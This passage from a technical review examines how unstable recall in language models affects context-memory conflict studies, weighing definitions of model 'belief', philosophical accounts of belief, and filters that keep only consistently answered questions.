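Unstable recall also affects which questions enter a study. Kortukov and colleagues, who used real documents, kept only questions that the model answered wrongly and whose document contradicted that answer. This left 54% of the Natural Questions set for Llama2-7B and 39% for Mixtral-8x7B. Using real documents has a clear advantage over using invented passages, since real systems retrieve documents to correct or update a model's answers. But a single wrong answer is enough to include a question, so the set can contain guesses and occasional slips as well as errors the model makes consistently.

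Keeping only the questions a model answers wrongly can increase the share of unstable ones. Suppose a model always answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to 200, and varies on the other 400, getting each right a quarter of the time. Asking each question once and keeping the wrong answers selects all 200 questions the model always gets wrong and about 300 of the unstable ones. The unstable share rises from 40% of the original set to about 60% of the selected set. For each unstable question, the document states an answer that the model sometimes gives without it, as in the last row of the first table.

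In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested how often a model that answers a question wrongly can also answer it correctly. They took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had failed closed-book, and asked them again with different wordings, instructions and decoding settings, but no hints. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors turned into correct answers under at least one variation, while 36% never did. The remaining 2% involved expressions of uncertainty.

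The 62% figure is generous, because one correct answer in many attempts is enough to count a question as recoverable, and some correct answers may be lucky guesses. On the recoverable questions, the median share of correct answers across 30 wordings was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. So the models usually still get these questions wrong, but they sometimes give the right answer, at a rate not far from the 20% in the example.

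Many of the errors that never turned correct were not firm beliefs either. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", the share of errors that stayed wrong and confident throughout fell from 36% to 4%, and the uncertain share rose to 32%. Their rule for classifying questions as uncertain is broad, since a single admission of uncertainty under any condition removes a question from the confident group. Even so, a study that asks only for short answers will record many answers that the model would sometimes have withheld. Kortukov and colleagues used worked examples to get closed-book answers in the right format, and these examples probably also encouraged the model to answer rather than decline.

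Faghih and colleagues found similar instability in a stronger model. Among the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 did not answer correctly as originally worded, 42% received at least two different grades across wordings. Some of those changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

### How far this affects the findings of Kortukov and colleagues

Kortukov and colleagues mainly found that models rarely keep a wrong answer once a real document corrects it (on average, 1.6% of cases for Llama2-7B and 2.2% for Mixtral). When they dropped their selection filters and compared answers by exact match, Llama2-7B appeared to keep its answer on 7.3% of Natural Questions rather than 1.4%.

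Guesses among the selected questions could make models look more willing to update than they are, because a model that guessed has no settled answer to keep. A rough bound suggests that the average rate of keeping answers would still be low with guesses excluded. Suppose that 62% of Llama2-7B's errors were recoverable, as with the models in Kim and colleagues' study, and that it never kept its answer on those. Its overall rate of 1.6% would then come entirely from the other 38% of errors, and the rate among those would be 1.6/0.38, or about 4%.

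A manual check by Kortukov and colleagues supports this. They read 100 of Mixtral's outputs on Natural Questions that matched neither expected answer. If the model had ignored the document and produced a new answer from memory, that answer would usually be missing from the document, but only four were. Of the other outputs, 42 had the wrong format and 23 were actually correct. Outputs that matched neither answer made up 21.4% of all outputs on Natural Questions, so new answers from memory would make up only about 1%.

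In this study, *L* seems to be much closer to 1 than to 0.5, so unstable recall can do little to distort the labels. The prompt helps explain why. Kortukov and colleagues tried 30 instructions and chose the most accurate one for each dataset. For Natural Questions, the chosen instruction told the model to answer "by extracting information directly from the context". Their low rates therefore describe models told to use the document, and a prompt that left the choice open might give different results.

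Comparisons between models are less reliable because each model faced a different set of questions. On TriviaQA, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in 3.4% of cases, Mixtral in 6.2% and GPT-3.5-Turbo in 12.0%. But after selection, 33% of the questions remained for Llama2-7B, 15% for Mixtral and only about 10% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The more capable models may be more resistant to correction, or their few remaining errors may include a larger share of firm misconceptions or of correct answers that the dataset marks as wrong. These rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

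Kortukov and colleagues also found that a model is more likely to keep its wrong answer if that answer appears somewhere in the document, an effect they call parametric bias. In one example, the question is who headlined a Super Bowl halftime show. The model's closed-book answer is Beyoncé, but the document names Coldplay as the headliner and mentions Beyoncé as a guest. On Natural Questions, their figures imply that Llama2-7B kept its answer about 9% of the time when the document contained it and 0.6% of the time when it did not.

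This pattern could arise without any stored belief. Beyoncé is a plausible guess for a halftime show, and a model could pick her name out of the passage for the same reason. To test for a causal effect, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". Llama2-7B then kept that answer on 12.5% of Natural Questions, up from 1.4%. Masking the answer where it already appeared in the document lowered the rate from 1.4% to 0.7%.

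These experiments show that the model is more likely to repeat the name when it appears in the prompt. The role of memory is less clear, because a model might also copy a wrong name that it had never suggested. One possible control is to insert a different wrong answer of the same type, which would separate the effect of memory from the effect of appearing in the prompt.

### Identical wording and greedy decoding

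Researchers can keep the recorded memory answer from varying by using the same wording with and without the text, and greedy decoding both times. If adding the text did not change the model's recall, the model would give the recorded answer whenever the text did not determine the output, and the ratio would correctly measure 1 − *L* for that wording.

Even then, the result would hold for only one wording of the question. A study would record LLaMA2-7B's memorized answer about the Christmas song as Brandy Clark or Mark Lowry, depending on which of two wordings it used.

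The other difficulty is that the two prompts differ, because only one contains the added text. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from the whole prompt, so any addition can shift them, even if it is unrelated to the question. Under greedy decoding, a small shift can change the answer. If a model gives one name a probability of 41% and another 39%, a shift of a few percentage points can reverse their order. The answer can therefore change even when the text's claim did not cause the shift, and the study then labels the new answer "context-following" or "neither".

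Fouilhé and colleagues measured how much irrelevant text can change a model's answers under greedy decoding. They placed a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question. For Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of this filler raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. The effect varied in other model families, and the same kind of filler lowered that share by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and 39 in Ministral-3 models. Filler made of true statements about other countries' capitals lowered the share in Pythia models of almost every size.

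The form of the question mattered even more. With the same false statement in front, Qwen3-14B's share of memorized answers differed by 95 percentage points between a question-and-answer format and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". These tests do not isolate changes in recall, because the false statement was present in all of them. The filler or the phrasing may have changed how much weight the model gave to the false statement, in which case *L* varies with the prompt, as *q* does. Either way, a ratio measured with one template describes only that template, even with greedy decoding.

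Many studies word their closed-book and open-book prompts differently. Kortukov and colleagues used worked examples in the closed-book prompt but not in the main open-book one. When they added worked examples to the open-book prompt, Mixtral kept its wrong answer more often on four of the six datasets and equally often on the other two. On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions, the rate rose from 3.4% to 7.4%. Llama2-7B showed no consistent change. Mixtral's increase is what one would expect if more similar prompts make the model recall the same answer more often, but the examples may also have changed how it processed the documents.

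## What counts as the model's belief

Researchers who run conflict studies use "belief" loosely, usually for whatever they recorded as the model's memory answer. This causes few problems if the model gives the same closed-book answer to every wording of a question. If its answers vary, the researchers have to decide what counts as its belief, and that decision can determine whether the question involves a conflict with the context.

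Suppose researchers ask a model where Ilse Varn, an invented composer, was born, using ten equivalent wordings and greedy decoding. The model answers Graz six times, Linz three times and Salzburg once. The table applies six definitions of belief to this case and shows whether, under each one, a text naming Linz or Vienna would contradict the model's memory.

| Definition of belief | What the model believes | Text says Linz | Text says Vienna |
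|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | Graz, Linz or Salzburg, depending on the wording | Conflict for 7 of 10 wordings | Conflict |
| Majority answer | Graz | Conflict | Conflict |
| Unanimous answer only | Nothing about the city | No conflict | No conflict |
| Whole distribution | 60% Graz, 30% Linz, 10% Salzburg | Contradicts 70% of answers | Contradicts all answers |
| Answer endorsed when asked yes or no | Any city to which it says yes | Conflict if it says no to Linz | Conflict if it says no to Vienna |
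| State read from activations | Any statement that a classifier reads as true | Conflict if "born in Linz" reads as false | Conflict if "born in Vienna" reads as false |

### Which research question each definition suits

A single greedy answer is enough when studying one fixed prompt. A company testing whether retrieved documents change the output of its own template needs only the answer from that template. If that template were one of the three Linz wordings, a text naming Linz would match the model's memorized answer, so the study would exclude the question.

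The majority answer is suitable when a study needs one label per question and that label should be the answer the model is most likely to repeat. But ten answers are a small sample. If the model's long-run rates were 60%, 30% and 10%, and its answers were independent, Linz would tie with or beat Graz in about a fifth of new sets of ten. The label "Graz" also doesn't show whether the split was 6-3-1 or 10-0.

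Some conflict studies keep only the questions that a model answers the same way every time. This suits research on what happens when a text contradicts a firm memory, but it cannot show how texts affect unstable answers, because it excludes the questions that produce them.

The whole distribution of a model's answers is useful for measuring how much a text changes its behaviour. If the model answers Linz three times out of ten without the text and eight times out of ten with it, the text has added five Linz answers. Wu and colleagues similarly describe a model as a mixture of views, each with a probability. However, a distribution doesn't provide a label for an individual output. Reducing it to a single number also loses information, since the semantic entropy of a 6-3-1 split is the same whichever city has six answers.

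Asking "Was Ilse Varn born in Graz?" is a different test, and the ten free answers do not determine its result. The model might say yes to Graz alone, to both Graz and Linz, or to none of the cities. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. A model named Queen Emma every time it was asked which queen co-founded the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii, but it said no when asked whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii.

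Defining belief as endorsement suits research on fact-checking, where a model judges claims made by others. It is less useful for predicting what the model will write when nobody suggests an answer. Sun and colleagues' condition for belief is a strict version of this definition. People who assert something normally present themselves as believing it, but Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Assertion and Belief* that models seem to have learned this convention as a fact about sentences rather than as a rule for speakers to follow.

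The last definition identifies the model's belief from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes these activations as input, to separate true statements from false ones. If the probe learns to do this, they can apply it to "Ilse Varn was born in Graz" and to the same sentence with other cities. The highest score might go to Graz, Linz or a city that the model never names in its answers. This definition suits questions about mechanisms, including whether a model holds information that its answers do not show. But it depends more on the measuring instrument than the other definitions do, because a probe can learn to detect something other than what the model takes to be true.

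### Philosophical accounts of unstable belief

Philosophers have described people with similarly mixed dispositions. According to Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, to believe something is to match a "dispositional stereotype" closely enough. The stereotype is the cluster of dispositions that people associate with the belief. Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge will tend to say so, look there when she wants a beer, feel surprised if there is none, and conclude that the fridge is not empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. A person who has only some of them may be in between, so that it is not quite right to say that she has the belief or that she lacks it.

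On this account, there may be no hidden fact about whether the model believes that Varn was born in Graz. It has only part of the profile for that belief. All ten answers place her birth in Austria, so the model may count as believing she was born there, provided that it also says so when asked directly and draws the obvious conclusions. A text that gives Munich as her birthplace would contradict this belief even under the unanimity rule.

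Schwitzgebel also excuses some failures to act on a belief. Joe may believe that he has beer and still deny it to a thirsty guest because he is stingy. The denial doesn't count against the belief, since it has a specific cause and Joe otherwise behaves as a believer would. Similarly, researchers could discount the three Linz answers if they all came from prompts with a misleading typo, but if they came from ordinary wordings, they would count as evidence against a belief in Graz. Schwitzgebel doubts that any explicit rule can separate excused failures from real ones, so researchers studying recall stability have to explain why they treat certain prompt changes as relevant.

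The same account casts doubt on defining belief as endorsement. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they were not. He regards them, too, as in-between believers. A model that endorses Graz but often answers Linz would be a milder case.

Conscious experience is central to Schwitzgebel's account, so tests of a model's behaviour could cover only part of it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two accounts that place less weight on experience. Narrow dispositionalism reduces belief and desire to behavioural dispositions. Interpretationism, which the paper attributes to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, holds that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can interpret as rational in light of them. On either view, researchers would look at how a model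 responds across many circumstances.

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) reject Schwitzgebel's account. They dispute that it handles in-between cases better than representationalism, the view that a belief is a representation in the mind. A simpler explanation of some of these cases is that the person is moderately confident.

Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) starts from the Lockean thesis, which is that a person believes a proposition if her credence in it is above some threshold. If we treat the frequencies of the ten answers as credences and set the threshold at 0.5, the model believes that Varn was born in Graz. At a threshold of 0.8, it has no belief naming a single city, but it does believe that she was born in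 Graz or Linz, since its credence in that is 0.9. A text naming Vienna contradicts that belief, but one naming Linz does not.

The frequency of an answer need not equal the model's credence, however, because greedy decoding hides how close the runner-up was.

Another possibility is that the model's information is divided into fragments. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) argue that to explain what people do, we need to know both what information they have and under what conditions they can access it. For example, most people know the word "dreamt" but can't produce it straight away when asked whether any English word ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo represent a mind by an "access table", which pairs each condition with the information available under it. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) develops the idea into a decision theory in which one state of mind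 has a family of credence functions, each for a different condition of choice.

For the Varn question, the table would have a row for each kind of prompt. If the model always answers Linz when completing a sentence and Graz when asked a full question, then a text naming Linz agrees with its memory in the first format and conflicts with it in the second. This view suits research on which prompts bring out which answers. But a table with a separate row for every wording could fit any set of answers, so the fragments explain something only if they predict the model's answers to new prompts.

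### Whether instability means that there is no belief

A more sceptical view is that answers this changeable do not express a belief at all. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis considered some coherence a precondition for having any beliefs.

Davidson's argument concerns a whole system of beliefs, so inconsistent answers about a composer's birthplace do not show that a model has no beliefs. The unanimity rule implies only that the model has no belief about that question. Davidson's argument would apply to the whole model if it were equally inconsistent about nearly everything.

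Another argument against attributing beliefs to language models comes from Murray Shanahan, who argues that a bare language model does not really know anything because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the way it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A model might likewise track what is true because that helps it predict text, though whether a given model does so is an empirical question.

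### Standards and tests for language models

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone, so they set four standards for counting an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. Coherence includes logical consistency, and it also requires the extracted belief to stay the same when a sentence is reworded but keeps its meaning. Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation works across subjects. Use means that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output.

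Researchers need several standards because a probe can meet one for the wrong reason. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that identified true statements with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A probe might also learn to recognise statements that are easy to verify online, which coincide with true statements in most test sets.

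For the Varn question, a coherent representation would favour the same city under all ten wordings, even though the model's answers vary. If the representation favoured Graz every time but the model answered Linz in three cases, the model would not be relying on it consistently, and researchers would have to ask what else had influenced those three answers.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its behaviour. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: deciding whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a social deduction game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case had an unknown yes-or-no fact and 16 prompts. For some prompts, the models had to say how probable the fact was, and for others they had to make a decision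 that depended on it.

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision *a*, they fit

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*), with *β* > 0,

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The formula requires a model to choose "yes" more often as *z* rises, while *α* and *β* let each prompt have its own threshold and amount of noise. They estimate *z* from some of a model's responses and predict the others.

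For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Less capable models were much harder to predict. In the best models, the answer to a single question asking for a probability had more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other responses combined.

Inconsistent decisions do not always mean inconsistent beliefs. Smolin and Wilder presented models with equivalent choices framed as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of error, or as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes when the choice was a bet. If the wording of a yes-or-no question about Varn's birthplace also changes how confident a model must be to say yes, the model could have the same confidence in Graz throughout and still endorse it under only some wordings.

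These results concern judgements made from information in the prompt, such as a patient's data or a game transcript, and each unknown had only two possible values. They do not show that one hidden number could explain how a model recalls a birthplace, which requires choosing among many cities.

A belief may also belong to a particular run rather than to the model. Smolin and Wilder let two models reason about a case several times, then asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A study that records a memory answer after one chain of reasoning may therefore record an answer the model would not have given after another. This is harmless if the study measures how that run responds to a new document, but it is a problem if the aim is to measure what the model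 has learned from training.

### Graded belief stability

Dies and colleagues propose a measure of how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other beliefs. They combine the Lockean thesis with the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's Humean thesis. Under the Humean thesis, a belief must stay above the threshold when the person supposes any other proposition that she does not take to be false, including those on which she has suspended judgement.

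The Humean thesis gives a yes-or-no verdict, which one troublesome proposition can decide. Dies and colleagues turn it into a score. Let *X* be the set of statements that the model does not disbelieve, apart from the belief *P* itself, and let *t* be the belief threshold. The graded stability of *P* is

*γ*(*P*) = (number of statements *x* in *X* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of statements in *X*).

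Suppose that a model believes that Varn was born in Graz, that *t* is 0.5, and that *X* contains four statements:

| Statement supposed to be true | Probability of Graz given that statement |
|---|---|
| Varn studied in Graz | 0.80 |
| Varn wrote operas | 0.60 |
| Varn's parents met in Linz | 0.55 |
| Varn was born in Linz | 0.00 |

The belief stays above the threshold in three cases out of four, so its score is 0.75. Under the original Humean thesis, it would not be stable at all. That thesis rules out any belief with an incompatible alternative that the model still treats as possible, because supposing the alternative reduces the belief's probability to zero. The graded score is more lenient, and a single such alternative lowers it less as *X* grows. If *X* contained a thousand statements and only the one about Linz lowered the probability below the threshold, the score would be 0.999.

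To calculate the score for real models, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither. They used labelled statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India", along with statements about made-up places for the "neither" class. They counted any statement the probe classed as true as a belief, even if it was false. They set *t* to the lowest probability of "true" among these beliefs. To estimate Pr(*P* | *x*), they gave the model a sentence of the form "Given *x*, *P*." and trained a second probe to judge whether the whole conditional was true.

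They applied the method to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters and release dates in 2024 or early 2025. The three domains were the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. They predicted each belief's stability from its probability alone. The median *R*², the share of variation in stability that the prediction explained, was 0.46 for cities, 0.39 for medicines and 0.47 for words. The strength of a belief, as measured by the probe, therefore explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

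Different models tended to have unusually stable or fragile beliefs about the same statements, so some of the remaining variation was systematic. The median correlations were modest, between 0.23 and 0.31. Dies and colleagues note that this agreement could come from the shared statements or the probing method rather than from how each model's beliefs fit together.

The content of *X* makes a low score hard to interpret. The dataset sizes imply that each belief about a city was tested against roughly a thousand other statements, mostly about different cities. The location of Surat has no bearing on whether Oslo is in Norway, so a low score may show that almost any preceding sentence disturbs the probe's reading, rather than that the model's belief about Oslo is weak.

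The researchers also tested whether the score predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each statement was true, and then challenged its answer three times. After each challenge, they measured how far the probability of the original answer had moved in either direction. On average, it moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain.

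The median difference was only 1.1 percentage points for cities, 2.6 for medicines and 2.2 for words. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, was entirely below it in one, and included zero in the other 24. The consistent direction is evidence of a real association, but the 36 results are not independent, because the models judged many of the same statements.

Graded stability helps identify which of two equally confident judgements is more likely to shift under pressure, but it does not show whether the shift would be a mistake. A false belief can be highly stable, and a model that gives one up when it sees good evidence is working as it should. The method also requires access to the model's activations and applies to statements researchers have written in advance, not to free answers.

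### Neighborhood consistency

Xu, Zhao and colleagues use only the model's answers. They reason that a model with a robust belief should also know related facts. For each of 2,000 questions, they prepared about eight related ones, which they call its neighborhood. These ask about attributes of the correct answer, facts that follow from it, or how it differs from similar people or things. The score for a fact is

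*S* = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*),

where *p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the same rates for the *m* related questions. If a model is always right about the main fact and is right 100%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the time on four related ones, the score is about 0.62. A single related question that the model never gets right reduces the score to zero.

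The paper opens by reporting that Qwen3-30B answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 runs, but that its accuracy on them fell to 33.8% once the researchers added misleading context. They call this a collapse under "mild contextual interference". In that test, however, the prompt contained answers from several other AI systems, all of which confidently gave the same plausible wrong answer. That is a direct context-memory conflict, and calling it mild is misleading.

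The main experiments, which again used questions the models answered correctly every time, produced smaller drops after a single piece of interference. In the test with simulated peers, accuracy fell to 71–77%, depending on the model, for the 35% of facts with the lowest neighborhood scores, and to 81–88% for the 35% with the highest. Even when all the peers were wrong, Qwen3-30B was still 62% accurate on the low-scoring facts and 81% accurate on the high-scoring ones. The 33.8% figure therefore looks like an extreme case. The broader claim still holds, because models sometimes abandoned an answer they had given 30 times when others disagreed.

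One of their examples suggests how a weak neighborhood could make an answer unstable. A model always answered correctly that a railroad began in Belfast, a city in Waldo County, Maine, but when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. After reading a text that placed Burnham Junction in that county, it changed its answer about the railroad to Burnham Junction, which fitted the county named in the railroad question.

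Familiarity could also explain much of the difference between the two groups. Another language model's popularity ratings had a median of about 7 out of 10 for the high-scoring facts and about 4 for the low-scoring ones, which were also harder. The comparison did not match facts on popularity or difficulty, so it cannot show whether having learned related facts makes a model's answer more robust or whether models are simply better on popular subjects in every respect.

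Neighborhood consistency helps decide which correct answers to trust when a model will see other people's claims, but it is a poor general definition of belief because it counts only correct answers. If Varn had been born in Linz, the model's score could not exceed 0.3, and a model that answered Graz every time would also score zero. Researchers therefore cannot use it to grade memory answers in a study like that of Kortukov and colleagues, which keeps only the questions that a model got wrong.

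## Keeping only questions answered consistently

Researchers can avoid many of the labelling errors that unstable recall causes by testing only the questions that a model answers the same way every time, so that only a unanimous answer counts as a belief. If a model names Graz under every wording of the question about Ilse Varn's birthplace, researchers can reasonably treat "Graz" as its memorized answer. If the model then switches to Vienna after reading a text that names Vienna, the text probably caused the change. Researchers still have to decide how much agreement to require, and discarding questions limits what their results can show.

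### Setting up the filter

A filter starts with several wordings of each question. Li and colleagues used seven, which ChatGPT wrote and Llama 3.1 8B checked for the same meaning, and the researchers replaced any that failed. For PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from templates, they paraphrased the template for each type of question instead of each question. This saves work, but one faulty template affects every question of its type.

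The wordings used to check consistency should also include the format of the later test. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, shuffling the options changed many of Mistral-7B's answers, so a model that answers open questions consistently may still answer multiple-choice questions inconsistently.

The researchers then group the answers and check whether the largest group reaches a threshold. The model that places Varn's birth in Graz for six wordings out of ten would pass a 60% threshold but fail one that requires unanimity. The result also depends on how answers are grouped. Li and colleagues added an answer to a group if it matched any answer already there. Such a rule could put two different cities in one group, because "Graz" and "Linz" could each match the vague answer "Austria".

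Giving the same answer every time does not show that a model would reject the different answer in the text. A model might always answer that fishing is the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, but also answer yes when asked whether most residents work in fields such as IT and medicine. A text about IT work would then differ from the model's memorized answer without stating anything the model rejects. Researchers can rule this out by asking the model about the rival answer directly and keeping the question only if the model rejects that answer.

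Li and colleagues also dropped a question if the context answer matched any of the model's closed-book answers, so a text about Varn could name Vienna but not Linz or Salzburg. For Natural Questions, they compared the memory answer with its altered version to find the new name, number or date, then searched all seven closed-book answers for it.

If a study keeps only questions that get the same answer on every wording, applying the exclusion rule to those wordings adds nothing, because the model has given only one answer. The rule matters when the study accepts less consistency, or when researchers keep unstable questions on purpose, as Li and colleagues did to study memory strength. Catching rare answers takes many wordings. Researchers need 14 independent wordings for a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives 20% of the time, and 29 for an answer it gives 10% of the time.

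The rule is also hard to combine with real documents that correct a model's mistakes because, for many questions, the model sometimes gives the correct answer. If the errors in the study by Kortukov and colleagues were as recoverable as those that Kim and colleagues retested, a thorough exclusion rule would remove most of the questions.

### What agreement proves

Suppose a model gives the same answer to all seven wordings of a question. Let *p* be its stability, the chance that it gives this answer to a randomly drawn equivalent wording. If the wordings are independent draws, seven matches have probability *p*⁷. At *p* = 0.65 this is about 5%, so the result is evidence against values below 0.65 but not against higher ones. In general, *n* matches out of *n* give a one-sided 95% lower bound on *p* of 0.05^(1/*n*).

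| Wordings, all matching | Lower bound on true stability | Chance that an 80% stable answer passes | Chance that a 95% stable answer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 33% | 77% |
| 7 | 65% | 21% | 70% |
| 10 | 74% | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 86% | 1% | 36% |
| 59 | 95% | under 0.1% | 5% |

Seven matching answers are therefore compatible with a model that answers differently for one wording in three. Raising the lower bound on stability to 95% requires 59 matching answers, and a filter that strict would discard nearly every question with a true stability of 95%. A looser filter that accepts six matches out of seven keeps 96% of the questions that are 95% stable, but also 58% of those that are only 80% stable.

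The bound describes a single question. A filtered set as a whole is usually better than the bound suggests, and even a moderate filter can remove most of the labelling error. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, suppose 400 have one fixed answer, 300 have a main answer that the model gives 80% of the time, and 300 are split evenly between two answers. About 468 would pass a seven-wording filter, including 63 from the 80% group and 5 from the evenly split group. If the model then ignored the text and answered from memory, its answer would differ from the recorded one about 3% of the time, compared with 21% if all the questions were kept and the most common answer was recorded for each.

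However, real paraphrases are not independent draws, because a single model often writes them all in similar phrasing. If 20 paraphrases provide only as much variety as seven independent ones, the bound falls from 86% to 65%.

### Checking a model's stated evidence

Before researchers used rewording as a filter, Xie and colleagues checked whether a model's explanation supported its answer. They asked each question once and had the model give an answer followed by a paragraph of background. Of the ten instructions they had tried for this, they used the one that gave the most stable results. They then used a natural language inference model to classify whether the paragraph supported the answer. They checked 200 examples by hand and found this classifier 99% accurate.

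They then asked again with the model's own paragraph in the prompt, and finally required ChatGPT's paragraph for the opposing answer to support that answer. These are the numbers of PopQA questions left after each step for four of their eight models:

| Step | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14,267 | 14,267 | 14,267 | 14,267 |
| Model gives a usable answer | 12,435 | 14,194 | 14,197 | 14,219 |
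| Its paragraph supports the answer | 9,359 | 11,776 | 12,332 | 9,177 |
| Same answer after reading the paragraph | 8,920 | 11,437 | 11,733 | 7,624 |
| Opposing paragraph supports its own answer | 7,949 | 9,544 | 8,027 | 3,787 |

The support check removed 2,418 of GPT-4's questions, while asking the questions again removed only 339. The last step removed half of Vicuna-33B's remaining questions, even though it tests the quality of the opposing text rather than the model's memory.

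These checks are weaker tests of recall than rewording the question. A model can guess an answer and then write a paragraph that fits it. ChatGPT did something like this when it backed up its wrong answer about *The Cardinal* with details of the supposed producer's career. Asking again with that paragraph in the prompt does not help much, because the model can copy the answer from the paragraph.

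A changed answer does not always mean that recall was unstable. ChatGPT named Trudie Styler as Eliot Sumner's mother, but its background paragraph said only that Styler was married to Sumner's father, the musician Sting. When given the paragraph, ChatGPT replied that the information did not mention the mother. It was answering only from what the paragraph stated, and may well have had the fact memorized.

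Another experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests that many surviving answers were more than guesses. They gave ChatGPT one paragraph supporting its memory answer and one supporting the opposing answer, and it chose the memory answer 42.7% of the time. When they cut the memory answer's paragraph down to the bare answer, the figure hardly changed (43.9%). When they did the same to the opposing paragraph, ChatGPT chose the opposing answer 18.8% of the time, down from 56.7%. We would expect this if ChatGPT could supply the missing support from memory. But a plausible guess might produce a similar pattern, so the result does not replace a test with several wordings.

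### The yes-or-no filter of Sun and colleagues

Sun and colleagues tested whether a model endorses an answer. They began with about 13,700 questions for which existing passages support at least two answers, such as whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist. For each question, they asked the model separately whether each of two candidate answers was correct. A question passed only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other under greedy decoding. Two other models then checked that the passages led to the right answers, which removed at most 38 more questions for any model with reported counts.

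| Model | Questions kept | Share of starting set |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 177 | 1.3% |
| OLMo2-13B | 456 | 3.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2,893 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,250 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,217 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7,250 | 53% |

Differences in knowledge are unlikely to explain all of this. The filter kept 35 times as many questions for Qwen2.5-7B as for OLMo2-7B, which is about the same size, and more than for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Sensitivity to wording is also an unlikely explanation. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave the same answer across six wordings for about 70% to 85% of multiple-choice questions on average. Those questions had one correct answer, so they were probably easier to answer consistently than contested ones, but the gap between 70% and 1.3% is very large.

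A habit of saying yes could explain why so few questions survive. Sun and colleagues warn that models tend to confirm whatever answer a user proposes. If a model accepts 95% of the answers it would not have given itself, only about 5% of questions can pass, however much the model knows. A habit of saying no would have the same effect. It may also be reasonable for a model to accept both answers to some questions, since passages exist for both. The paper gives only the total number of questions dropped at this step. Separate counts for "yes to both", "no to both" and "changed between prompts" would show which explanation is right.

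Sun and colleagues call the remaining set a conservative lower bound on the model's beliefs. That is fair to the extent that the model may hold beliefs about many of the discarded questions, but the remaining answers aren't necessarily firm beliefs. A model that says yes to almost everything may reject a candidate answer because of its phrasing rather than anything it remembers.

The paper is also unclear about how much consistency the filter required. The main text describes several paraphrased prompts, but the appendix prints one yes-or-no prompt and doesn't give the number of variations. If only one prompt was used, the filter checked whether the model distinguished between the two answers, but not whether the model would give the same verdict if the prompt were reworded.

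In the main tests, the models wrote an explanation and then chose from four options, and they often failed to choose answers they had endorsed. When a passage supported the endorsed answer and the models were told to rely on the passage, accuracy was 57% for OLMo2-7B, 65% for Mistral-7B, 79% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87% for Qwen2.5-14B. OLMo2-13B scored 26%, about chance. It scored 58% with the same passages when told to ignore them and answer from its own belief, so some of its errors must come from how it handled the instructions.

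Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for three models, using only items that the model had answered correctly with the supporting passage. They report that the overall trends held, but the scores they print for this recheck look like running averages across the conditions. For OLMo2-7B, the rows for three of the four tasks are each exactly 100, 50, 33.3 and 25.

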